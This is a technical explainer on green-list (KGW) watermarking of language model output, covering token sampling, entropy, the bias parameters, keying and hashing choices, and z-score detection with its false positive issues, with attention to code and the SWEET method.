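# Green-list watermarks for language model text and the entropy threshold for code

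## What is a text watermark, and how does a model choose its words?

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the output of a language model. Readers do not notice it, but a program that knows the rule can detect it and so recognise the text as machine-made. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the best-known scheme, KGW, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (January 2023). At each step of writing, KGW makes the words in a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary, the green list, slightly more likely to be chosen. The list looks random, but anyone with the rule and its key can reproduce it. KGW works well on ordinary prose but badly on computer code. In *Who Wrote this Code?* (May 2023), Lee, Hong and colleagues proposed a fix called SWEET (Selective WatErmarking via Entropy Thresholding), which applies the green list only where several next words are plausible.

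Kirchenbauer and colleagues want to mark machine-written text because it can be used for automated election manipulation, fake news, and cheating on essays and coding assignments. They add that watermarks would also serve AI developers, who need to filter out the machine-written text filling the web if they want to train new models on human writing. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes tracing where a text came from, for example when a company wants to know whether a rival has trained a model on its outputs. For code, Lee and colleagues add plagiarism, licensing disputes and malware to the reasons for watermarking.

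An older way to detect machine-written text is to train a classifier on finished documents. With no planted signal to find, the classifier relies on existing differences between human and machine prose, such as how predictable each sentence is, and those differences may shrink as models improve. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noted that detectors for GPT-2 already had difficulty with GPT-3 text, and OpenAI withdrew its own classifier after six months because of its low accuracy. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), who built the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, list further weaknesses in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Classifiers do poorly on kinds of text missing from their training data, and they may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. However, *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025)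 notes that machine text still has recognisable features for classifiers to use.

A watermark's designers know exactly what pattern they planted and can calculate how often it would appear by chance, so detecting it doesn't require guessing from style. But a watermark can't identify text from a model whose operator never switched it on, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave it off. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content, but for unmarked text a classifier may be the only option.

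### From scores to words

To see where a pattern could hide, it helps to follow a model through a single step of writing. A language model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

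pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Here lᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because of the exponential, adding 1 to the logit of a single token multiplies that token's odds by e, or about 2.7.

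The program still has to pick a token. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, here "all". Greedy decoding is deterministic, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that the text it produces is generic and often repetitive. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. Either way, the program adds the new token to the text and repeats the computation.

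Plain sampling picks odd words fairly often, because the vocabulary contains thousands of unlikely tokens whose probabilities add up. One remedy is to divide every logit by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the most likely tokens; as it approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Other common settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p.

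KGW changes the logits before softmax. Other watermarks leave the probabilities unchanged and alter the random draw instead. Both kinds need several acceptable tokens to choose from, so the next question is how much choice the model has.

### Measuring the choice

The standard measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token has all the probability (a token with probability 0 contributes nothing to the sum) and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens, when all tokens are equally likely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues define a variant, spike entropy, for their theorems, but the idea is the same.

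Jurafsky and Martin's four words make a convenient test case, because temperature alone takes them from nearly certain to nearly even. At a temperature of 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, "the" has 0.05, and the other two round to zero. The entropy is

0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996 ≈ 0.2 nats.

At a temperature of 10 the probabilities are 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, and the entropy is

0.354 + 0.350 + 0.343 + 0.338 ≈ 1.38 nats,

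just short of the maximum for four tokens, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. To get a feel for these numbers, raise e to the power of the entropy. The result is the number of equally likely tokens that would offer the same amount of choice: about 1.2 in the nearly certain case and almost exactly 4 in the nearly even one.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
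| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.4 |

Entropy belongs to a position in the text before the model has picked a token, so the handy phrase "high-entropy tokens", which people often use, is a little misleading. The same token can appear at one position where the model has a lot of choice and at another where it has none. *EARL* (2025), a study of code that describes digital circuits, gives the example of the keyword "begin", which is nearly automatic in some contexts and uncertain in others.

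Entropy varies widely from token to token in real output. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about competition mathematics, at a temperature of 1. About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which leaves the model practically no choice, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The tokens with the most entropy were words that steer an argument, like "however", "because" and "suppose". Word endings and fragments of source code were among those with the least. Entropy was even more uneven in the circuit code in *EARL*, where over 80% of tokens were below 0.15. Neither sample is ordinary prose or everyday Python, so the exact figures won't carry over, but entropy is probably unevenly spread there too.

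### When the next word is forced

Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with two short sequences before describing their method. One is the typing exercise "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and the other is a line of code, `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`.

Nobody can tell whether a person or a machine wrote these examples, because the first tokens of each nearly determine the rest. Anyone who knows the sentence about the fox will finish it the same way. The code is a C-style loop that adds up the numbers in a list, and a programmer who has written `for (i=0; i<n;` will nearly always continue with `i++`, which moves on to the next number.

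So people and models write the same thing in such places, and the text contains no evidence of who produced it. A watermark could supply that evidence only by changing some of the tokens, and here a change does damage. Replacing "dog" with "cat" leaves the fox sentence readable, but it looks like a mistake and no longer serves its purpose of using every letter of the alphabet. Replacing `i++` with `i--` breaks the program, because the loop runs backwards past the start of the list.

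Dathathri and colleagues report the same weakness in their own scheme and describe it as common to watermarks that act during generation, because if a model almost always gives the same response to a prompt, the watermark has little to select from. They also name several things that lower entropy, including a low temperature, training on human feedback, and the use of larger, more advanced models, which tend to predict the next token with more certainty. The last of these suggests that a watermark that works well on one generation of models may work less well on the next.

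### Keeping score

Detection is a statistical test that tries to rule out a default explanation, called the null hypothesis. For KGW, the null hypothesis is that the text was produced without knowledge of the green-list rule. Both human writing and text from an unmarked model fit this hypothesis, so a negative result is very weak evidence about whether a machine was involved.

The detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector flags, and the true positive rate is the share of marked texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

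When few documents are watermarked, even a detector with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Phan and colleagues imagine a million documents, of which 0.1% have a watermark, and a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 900 documents and wrongly flags 999, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Lee and colleagues report their results on code at a false positive rate below 5%. At 5%, the same million documents would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms. That rate is fine for comparing methods, but a school or a court would need a much lower one.

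Researchers also use the AUROC, a single number that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no one would use in practice, it helps to look at the true positive rate as well.

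For code there is also the question of whether the program still works, and here the usual measure is pass@1: the estimated share of programming problems that a single generated program solves, as judged by automatic tests. The general version, pass@k, allows k attempts at each problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it, along with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They generate n programs per problem (200 in their case), count the number c that pass every test, and average this quantity over the problems:

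1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. If 50 of the 200 programs solve a problem, that problem therefore counts as 0.25.

Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. For one of their mid-sized models, it was 0.8 with a hundred attempts and 0.2 with one. This makes watermarking harder, because the low temperature that makes a single program most likely to work also removes much of the little entropy that code has.

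## How does a green list change what the model writes?

KGW acts on the model's predictions just before the program draws a token. It needs no retraining, so an operator can add it to any model that writes by sampling. Kirchenbauer and colleagues start with a simple version, in which each step of writing goes like this:

1. The model reads the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
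2. The program puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns an input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
3. That number becomes the seed, or starting point, of a pseudorandom number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence.
4. The program uses the sequence to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list of equal size.
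5. The program samples the next token from the green list only.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model can choose from only 25,000 at each position. The split depends only on the previous token, not on the model's probabilities or the meanings of the words, so a detector can repeat steps 2 to 4 on a finished text without the model and count the green tokens.

### The hard rule and "Barack Obama"

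Banning the red list outright leaves a very strong signal. Someone who doesn't know the rule writes a red token about half the time, so the chance of a dozen green tokens in a row is 1 in 4,096.

The hard rule causes problems when the model has no real choice of next token. In many collections of text, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the rule may put "Obama" on the red list, forcing the model to write something else. Because the list depends only on the previous token, the split after "Barack" is the same every time. If each name is a single token, the model could never write "Barack Obama" under about half of all possible hash functions.

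The damage to code would be far greater. Most useful programs contain many more than ten forced tokens, but even with only ten, each with an independent one-in-two chance of being green, all ten would be green about once in 1,000 attempts.

### The soft rule

The soft rule gives green tokens a bonus instead of banning red ones. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then applies softmax as usual. The size of the green list also becomes adjustable: a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and the rest is red. For a green token k, the new probability is

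p̂ₖ = exp(lₖ + δ) / [Σ_red exp(lᵢ) + Σ_green exp(lᵢ + δ)]

and for a red token it is

p̂ₖ = exp(lₖ) / [Σ_red exp(lᵢ) + Σ_green exp(lᵢ + δ)].

The four words that might follow "So long and thanks for" had probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Suppose "the" and "that" are green and δ is 2. Then "the" rises to 0.67 and "that" to 0.16, while "all" falls to 0.12 and "your" to 0.04. The probabilities of both green words have about doubled, and those of both red words have dropped to a little over a quarter of what they were. The relative probabilities within each list haven't changed, so "the" is still about four times as likely as "that".

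The bonus can also change the output of greedy decoding, because a green token overtakes the red token with the highest logit if the gap between their logits is less than δ. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives an example with the small model GPT-2 and the prompt "Alice and Bob are". The model continues "both in the same room" without a watermark and "both still alive and well" with a δ of 2.5. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the watermark alone accounts for the difference. Both continuations read naturally, which the soft rule relies on.

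### The chance of a green token

How often does the soft rule produce a green token? Let a be the total probability of all the green tokens before the bias. Adding δ to a logit multiplies its exponential by e^δ, so the green share grows from a to a·e^δ while the red share stays at 1 − a. The two no longer add up to 1, and softmax divides by their new total, a·e^δ + 1 − a. The chance of a green token is therefore

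a·e^δ / (1 + a(e^δ − 1)).

When γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.39. If the model has many plausible tokens, about half of their probability will be on green tokens, so a ≈ 0.5 and the chance of choosing a green token is 3.69 / 4.19 ≈ 0.88. Without the watermark, it would be about 0.5.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99, like "Obama" after "Barack", and the green and red lists share the remaining 0.01 equally. If that token is green, a is 0.995 and the chance of a green token is 0.999. If it is red, a is 0.005 and the chance is only 0.036. The two cases are equally common, so the average is about 0.518, barely above the 0.5 of unmarked text. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities of the most likely token.

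| Probability of the favourite | Chance of green if it is green | Chance of green if it is red | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No favourite | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 0.518 |
| 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.502 |

The soft rule therefore has less effect where the model is certain, and the program doesn't need to identify those positions. With these settings, 0.88 is also the highest possible average green share, because an uneven split loses more when a is low than it gains when a is high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues came fairly close with news-like prose, in which 200-token texts contained an average of 159.5 green tokens, or 80%.

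The soft rule is gentler than the hard one, but it can still do harm where the model is nearly certain of the next token. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, that falls to 0.96 when the token is red and rises only to 0.994 when it is green. Averaged over the two cases, the model picks a different token 2.3% of the time instead of 1%. This hardly matters in prose, but it seems a poor tradeoff in code, because the risk of a wrong token more than doubles while the watermark gains almost no extra evidence.

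### Choosing the strength and the share

A larger δ makes the watermark stronger but distorts the text more. A δ of 1 multiplies the odds of a green token by 2.7, a δ of 2 by 7.4 and a δ of 5 by 148. As δ grows without limit, the soft rule approaches the hard one. In the notes to their released code, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 2 for normal use. They add that models with very low-entropy output, such as those trained to follow instructions, may need a larger δ, which is slightly awkward because these models also have the fewest plausible alternatives for each token.

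The share γ matters less. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, an even spread of probability gives a green token 71% of the time. That is lower than 88%, but it is nearly three times the rate expected by chance, whereas 88% is less than twice. Smaller lists therefore make the watermark easier to detect, up to a point. The original experiments supported a γ of 0.1, but the notes to the code recommend 0.25, describe the advantage as minor, and give 0.25 to 0.75 as a reasonable range. Hugging Face's built-in version of the watermark also defaults to γ = 0.25 and δ = 2.

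### What temperature does to the bias

All these figures assume a temperature of 1. At other temperatures, the order of operations matters. If the program adds δ to a green logit l and then divides by the temperature T, the result is

(l + δ) / T = l/T + δ/T,

so the effective bias is δ/T. If it divides first and adds δ afterwards, the bias stays at δ.

The released code adds the bias before it applies the temperature. KGW's inventors published a demonstration on Hugging Face (2023) that passes the watermark to the text-generation library as a "logits processor", a step that modifies logits, and sets the temperature to 0.7 by default. A record of changes to the library, Hugging Face's *Generate*, shows the relevant code before and after a reorganisation, and in both versions user-supplied processors run before the temperature step.

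A δ of 2 at a temperature of 0.7 therefore acts as a bias of about 2.9. It multiplies the odds of a green token by 17 rather than 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely without the bias, the model now picks a green one 95% of the time rather than 88%. In the four-word example, at a temperature of 0.5 and with "the" and "that" green, the chance of a green word is 0.97 if the bias is applied before the temperature and 0.79 if it is applied after.

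At 0.2, a typical temperature for code, the effective bias is 10, which multiplies the odds by 22,000. This still isn't equivalent to the hard rule, because the low temperature also multiplies the gaps between logits by five. But it does make the outcome more abrupt. A red favourite is nearly always chosen if its original logit exceeds that of its best green rival by clearly more than δ, and almost never chosen if the lead is clearly smaller. When δ is 2, a lead of δ means the favourite is about 7.4 times as likely as its rival at a temperature of 1.

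In this library, top-k and top-p also come after the bias, so the bias can move a green token into the shortlist and push a red one out. A reported δ therefore means little without the temperature and the order of the steps. For instance, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) used a δ of 2 at a temperature of 0.7 in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. A study with the same δ at a temperature of 1 would test a weaker watermark.

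### Public and private keys

In the version described so far, anyone who knows the hash function and the random generator can recompute the lists. This public mode lets others, such as a social media company, run the detector on their own computers. But it also shows them which tokens are green, which helps people remove or forge the watermark.

In private mode, the operator adds a secret key to the input of the hash. Without the key, outsiders can't tell green tokens from red ones, so they have to send a text to the operator's detection service to test it. If that service is open to the public, the operator has to watch for people who submit many slight variations of one text. The released code includes a default key, 15485863 (the millionth prime number), which Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn operators not to use in a real deployment.

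Watermarks without green lists can also use secret keys. The watermark described by Raschka (2026) in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* also takes its seed from a secret key and the preceding tokens, but it uses the seed to steer the random draw. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, avoid the choice between public and private modes by using two keys, a private one that lets only the operator mark text and a public one that lets anyone detect the mark. To do this, they replaced the surplus of green tokens with an embedded cryptographic signature.

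An operator can also hold several secret keys and pick one at random for each response, which makes the lists harder for outsiders to work out. If γ is 0.5 and every token is green under exactly half of the keys, no token is favoured on average across responses. The detector has to try every key, and each try adds a chance of a false alarm, so each test needs a slightly stricter detection threshold.

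Giving every user a separate key would let a detector trace a marked text to an account. This works for a dozen keys but not for millions. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) point out in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that the detector would have to test every key in turn, at a time when ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users. Their scheme instead encodes a user's identity with a much smaller set of keys.

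### How many previous tokens to hash

The program can hash the last h tokens together instead of one. A larger h helps the operator keep the lists secret. With h = 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are at most 50,000 different lists, but with h = 2 there are 2.5 billion possible contexts. A larger h also makes the bias for or against a particular word less consistent. With h = 1, "Obama" is made either more likely or less likely every time the model writes "Barack", whereas with h = 4 the effect varies with the words before "Barack".

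A larger h makes the watermark more fragile. If an editor changes one token, the green lists change at each of the next h positions, and the tokens there are green only by chance. With h = 5 and γ = 0.5, an average of 2.5 of the next five tokens will be red. For this simple way of hashing, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested an h of 2 or 3.

At the other extreme, h = 0 uses the same green list at every position in every text. Zhao and colleagues studied this version in 2023, and Wang (2025) credits the green-red scheme to both them and KGW's inventors in *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*. Editing a word can't change the colour of any other word, so the watermark is as robust to edits as a green list can be. But the model always favours the same half of the vocabulary, and the watermark's secrecy depends on a single list.

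A compromise is to look at several previous tokens but let only one of them determine the list. The program hashes each token in the window separately and uses the smallest result as the seed. If h is 4, each token is in the windows of four later positions. Changing that token changes the list at each position about a quarter of the time, so only about one of the four gets a new list. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends this method by reducing the number of different values the hash can produce, so that several tokens in the window can independently lead to the same list. It also works with separate parts of the vocabulary to limit the harm to text quality.

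### Including the token itself

In the self-hash variant, a candidate token's colour depends on the candidate itself as well as on the tokens before it. Because the next token is not yet known, the program tests candidates one by one, checking whether each would be green if the model wrote it.

The first published version does this greedily. It starts with the most likely token and moves down the ranking until it finds a green one. If the next candidate's logit is more than δ below the top one, it stops and writes the top token. In the four-word example, if the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the" and 0.1 for "your", and only "your" is green among these three, the program writes "your" when δ = 2. When δ = 1 it writes "all", because the logit for "your" is 1.1 below the top one. A later version colours every candidate in the same way and then adds δ to the logits of the green ones, so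 it also works with ordinary sampling.

Self-hash widens the window by one token without making the watermark depend on another neighbour. It is slower because the program has to compute a hash for every candidate token in the vocabulary. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say their own implementation is slow, but they expect a well-engineered one to add very little overhead to running the model. They recommend self-hash with h = 4 as the default, and a smaller h for operators who care more about the watermark surviving edits.

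The choice of scheme hardly affects detection of unedited text. In their follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared self-hash at h = 4 with the plain scheme at h = 1 on texts of 200 and 600 tokens. Both schemes had an AUROC above 0.999, so operators can choose between them based on secrecy, speed and robustness.

### Beam search

Sampling picks one token at a time and can't change earlier choices. Beam search extends several partial texts, or beams, and keeps those with the highest total scores. When the scores include the green bonus, the search can keep a beam with a red token because that token leads to a run of natural green ones.

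Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using about 500 texts of 200 tokens for each setting. With γ = 0.5 and a weak bias of δ = 1, their detector caught 77% of the marked texts when the model sampled and 87% when it used eight beams. With δ = 2, the detector already caught 98.4% with sampling, and eight beams raised this only to 99.2%. Eight beams also allowed a stronger watermark with very little increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly another model predicts the text.

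However, beam search with eight beams takes much more computation than with one, and it lacks the variety that sampling provides. It also tends to produce short texts, which the researchers prevented by not letting the model stop early. Beam search is therefore suitable only for some uses.

The detector needs the hash, the key and γ, but not δ, whichever decoding method the model uses. An operator could therefore use a smaller δ for code than for prose and keep the same detector, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out. SWEET goes further and removes the bias entirely at positions where the next token has low entropy, but its detector must then identify those positions.

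## How does the detector decide that a text is watermarked?

The detector for plain KGW uses the key to rebuild the green lists, counts the green tokens in the text and calculates how likely such a count would be by chance. It needs the model's tokenizer to split the text into tokens, but not the model itself, so detection is fast and takes little compute. The detector skips the first h tokens because they have no complete context to hash.

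### From a count to a z-score

Suppose the writer doesn't know the green-list rule. Each token is then green with probability γ, and if the tokens are independent, the number of green tokens G in a text of T tokens has a binomial distribution:

P(G = g) = C(T, g) γ^g (1 − γ)^(T − g)

To find its mean and variance, score each token 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red. The average score is γ. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the average squared score is also γ, and the variance is γ − γ², or γ(1 − γ). Means add up, and so do the variances of independent quantities, so G has a mean of γT and a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). The z-score is the surplus of green tokens divided by the standard deviation:

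z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In the news-like prose that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, an average of 159.5 out of 200 tokens were green, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z is about 8.4.

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent contributions roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A normal variable has a 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ chance, about 3 in 100,000, of being more than 4 standard deviations above its mean. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give this as the false positive rate for a threshold of z = 4. The test uses only the upper tail because a shortage of green tokens is not evidence of a watermark. With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens needs at least 129 green ones to exceed the threshold.

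The p-value of a text is the chance of getting at least as many green tokens as it contains if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value alone does not give the chance that a person wrote the text, because that also depends on how common watermarked texts are.

### 28 green tokens out of 36

Kirchenbauer and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a model continues a paragraph about watermarks, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Without the watermark, the model wrote 56 tokens with a z-score of 0.31 and a p-value of 0.38. That corresponds to 15 green tokens, where chance would give 14. With the watermark it wrote 36 tokens, of which 28 were green and only 9 would be by chance. The formula gives

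z = (28 − 9) / √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 19 / 2.60 ≈ 7.31.

The published figures differ slightly, with a z-score of 7.4 and a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Under the normal distribution, a z-score of 7.31 corresponds to a p-value of 1.3 × 10⁻¹³.

With only 36 tokens, it is easy to calculate the exact p-value by adding up the binomial probabilities of 28 green tokens, 29, and so on up to 36. The first term is

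C(36, 28) × 0.25²⁸ × 0.75⁸ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

The second is 3.9 × 10⁻¹², and the rest add very little. The total is about 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 22 billion, which is more than 700 times the published p-value but still overwhelming evidence of a watermark.

The normal approximation is inaccurate here for two reasons. First, the central limit theorem keeps the absolute error small, but an error of one in a billion, though negligible near the middle of the distribution, is very large relative to the probability in this tail. Second, the binomial distribution is lopsided when γ = 0.25. The count can fall only 9 below its mean but rise 27 above it, so the upper tail is longer than the normal distribution's.

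The same problem affects the threshold of 4, though much less. The table gives the exact chance that an unmarked text passes this threshold, assuming independent tokens. The normal approximation gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every row.

| γ | Tokens | Green tokens needed | Exact false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 36 | 20 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.25 | 200 | 75 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 305 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
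| 0.5 | 200 | 129 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The approximation slightly overstates the false positive rate when the vocabulary is split evenly (γ = 0.5). At the recommended γ of 0.25, the real rate is two to three times the stated one for texts of up to a few hundred tokens.

In measurements for their 2023 reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that very short texts needed a z-score threshold closer to 4 for a false positive rate of 0.1%, although the theoretical threshold is 3.09. For example, in a ten-token text with γ = 0.25, seven or more green tokens occur by chance 0.35% of the time. This exceeds 0.1%, so the detector must require eight, which gives a z-score of 4.02.

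The simplest remedy is to skip the normal approximation and use the binomial distribution directly. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) does this with the regularized incomplete beta function, which gives the whole tail in one step. The chance of at least G green tokens is I_γ(G, T − G + 1). The version in the paper's appendix is off by one and leaves out the chance of exactly G, which would make the p-value in the 36-token example 11 times too small.

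### Why repeated phrases cause false alarms

Both the exact calculation and the approximation assume that tokens are independent. But the same context always produces the same list, so the tokens of a repeated phrase get the same colours each time.

A 200-token text by a human writer might contain "Barack Obama" 20 times. If h = 1, γ = 0.5 and each name is a single token, half of all keys make all 20 occurrences of "Obama" green. With such a key, the text reaches the threshold of 129 if at least 109 of the other 180 tokens are green. The probability of this is about 0.3%, which is about a hundred times what the false positive rate should be.

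Suppose every phrase in a text occurs r times. The green count then moves in steps of r, and its standard deviation is √r times what the formula gives. If r is 4, a z-score of 4 is only 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector wrongly flags 2.3% of such texts instead of 0.003%. The error grows with the length of the text, because common phrases occur more often in longer texts.

To correct for repeats, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each sequence only once, where a sequence is a token together with the h tokens that determine its list. Later occurrences count as neither green nor red and don't add to T. In the example, T drops from 200 to 181, assuming nothing else repeats. A larger h also helps, because longer sequences repeat less often. Skipping repeats may also make the detector more sensitive, since a repeated phrase usually has low entropy and contributes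 little to the watermark.

The reliability study measured false positive rates with and without this correction, using the scheme with h = 1. Without it, the detector flagged slightly more unmarked texts than the p-values predicted, and adding it brought the rates much closer to the predictions. As texts got longer, the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate settled at the theoretical 3.09 when the detector ignored repeats, but stayed above it when the detector counted them. The excess was small in these tests, so the calculations above describe unusual documents, such as song lyrics or forms. Source code, which repeats a lot of syntax, may be closer to these than to ordinary prose.

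Sander and colleagues tested the correction on a much larger scale. They studied whether a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, an effect they call radioactivity. The traces are so weak that they had to score up to millions of tokens, and at that length even slight dependence between tokens could produce a false signal. To check for this, they used a model never trained on watermarked text, for which the p-value should average 0.5. With repeats removed, the average was slightly below 0.5 after 750,000 tokens in one setting and after 1.5 million in another. They suspect that the remaining bias comes from shorter sequences that still repeat inside longer ones.

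A model that repeats part of a watermarked prompt reproduces its green tokens, even if it has learned nothing from watermarked text. Sander and colleagues therefore ignored any context that had already appeared in the prompt. Quoting a chatbot in an essay can cause the same problem. The quotation really is watermarked, so the false positive rate doesn't cover this case, and a high z-score doesn't show who wrote the rest of the essay.

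### When is the test exact?

Even without repeats, the binomial distribution isn't quite exact for KGW, because its green lists have a fixed size. Suppose 25,000 of 50,000 tokens are green after "the". If one token is green, only 24,999 of the other 49,999 are, so each of them is very slightly less likely to be green. Two different tokens that follow the same context are therefore not fully independent.

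Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, avoid this by colouring each token independently, as if by tossing a biased coin. The size of the green list then varies a little, but once the detector has removed repeats, the green count of an unmarked text follows the binomial distribution exactly. They designed their watermark for diffusion models, which can fill in tokens in any order, but this argument also applies to models that write from left to right.

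They also worked out the correct variance for lists of a fixed size. Let V be the size of the vocabulary, and let m be the number of different tokens that follow a given context in the text. Then

Var(G) = Tγ(1 − γ) × [1 − Σ m(m − 1) / (T(V − 1))],

where the sum is over all contexts and T no longer includes repeats. If "the" comes before 50 different tokens in a 1,000-token text, and V is 50,000, this context reduces the variance by 50 × 49 / (1,000 × 49,999), or about 0.005%. In simulations with a toy vocabulary of 15 tokens, the z-scores clearly departed from the normal distribution. The departure almost disappeared with a larger vocabulary, and real vocabularies are thousands of times larger.

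A second paper, *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025), proves that the z-test with this corrected variance approaches the right false positive rate as texts get longer. The proof requires the text to be independent of the green lists, the detector to count each sequence once, and no single context to account for too many of the tokens. It groups the tokens by context. Different contexts have unrelated green lists, so the groups are independent, and the central limit theorem applies to the sum of their green-token counts.

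KGW's formula leaves out the correction, so it slightly overestimates the variance and gives a z-score that is slightly too low. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore describe the original test as conservative. Leaving out the correction does have that effect, but it is tiny compared with the error of the normal approximation in short texts. The proof concerns the limit of long texts, so it doesn't rule out the doubled false positive rate at 200 tokens and γ = 0.25.

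An operator who already uses fixed-size lists can still get an exact test by counting each context only once, whatever token follows it. Each counted token is then checked against a different list, so there is no dependence to correct. Sander and colleagues preferred to count each combination of context and token once because this leaves more tokens to score.

### Could a better test replace counting?

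In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried eight tests of whether data fit an expected distribution on three other watermarks, and found that they often beat the usual detectors. Those watermarks give each token a score with many possible values, so the shape of the distribution contains useful information. The researchers left out green lists because each token is only green or not, and if the order of the tokens doesn't matter, the number of green tokens already contains all the useful information.

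The order of tokens matters when only part of a document comes from the model. For this case, Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed a test called WinMax, which finds the continuous stretch of text with the highest z-score. WinMax clearly outperformed the ordinary test when only 10% of a document was watermarked, and the two performed about equally well when the share was larger. They also tried a test based on the lengths of unbroken runs of green tokens, but it did not improve detection.

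The usual thresholds don't work for WinMax. A 200-token text contains about 20,000 stretches, and the highest of so many z-scores will often be large by chance. The stretches overlap, so there is no simple formula for the correction. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead set the threshold by running the test on unmarked text. Other detectors give some tokens more weight or ignore those with low entropy, so they need information about the model's predictions as well as the colours.

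### Screening many texts

A false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 is low for a single essay. But a university that checks 100,000 unmarked essays should expect about three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 96%. A company that checks a billion unmarked web pages should expect tens of thousands.

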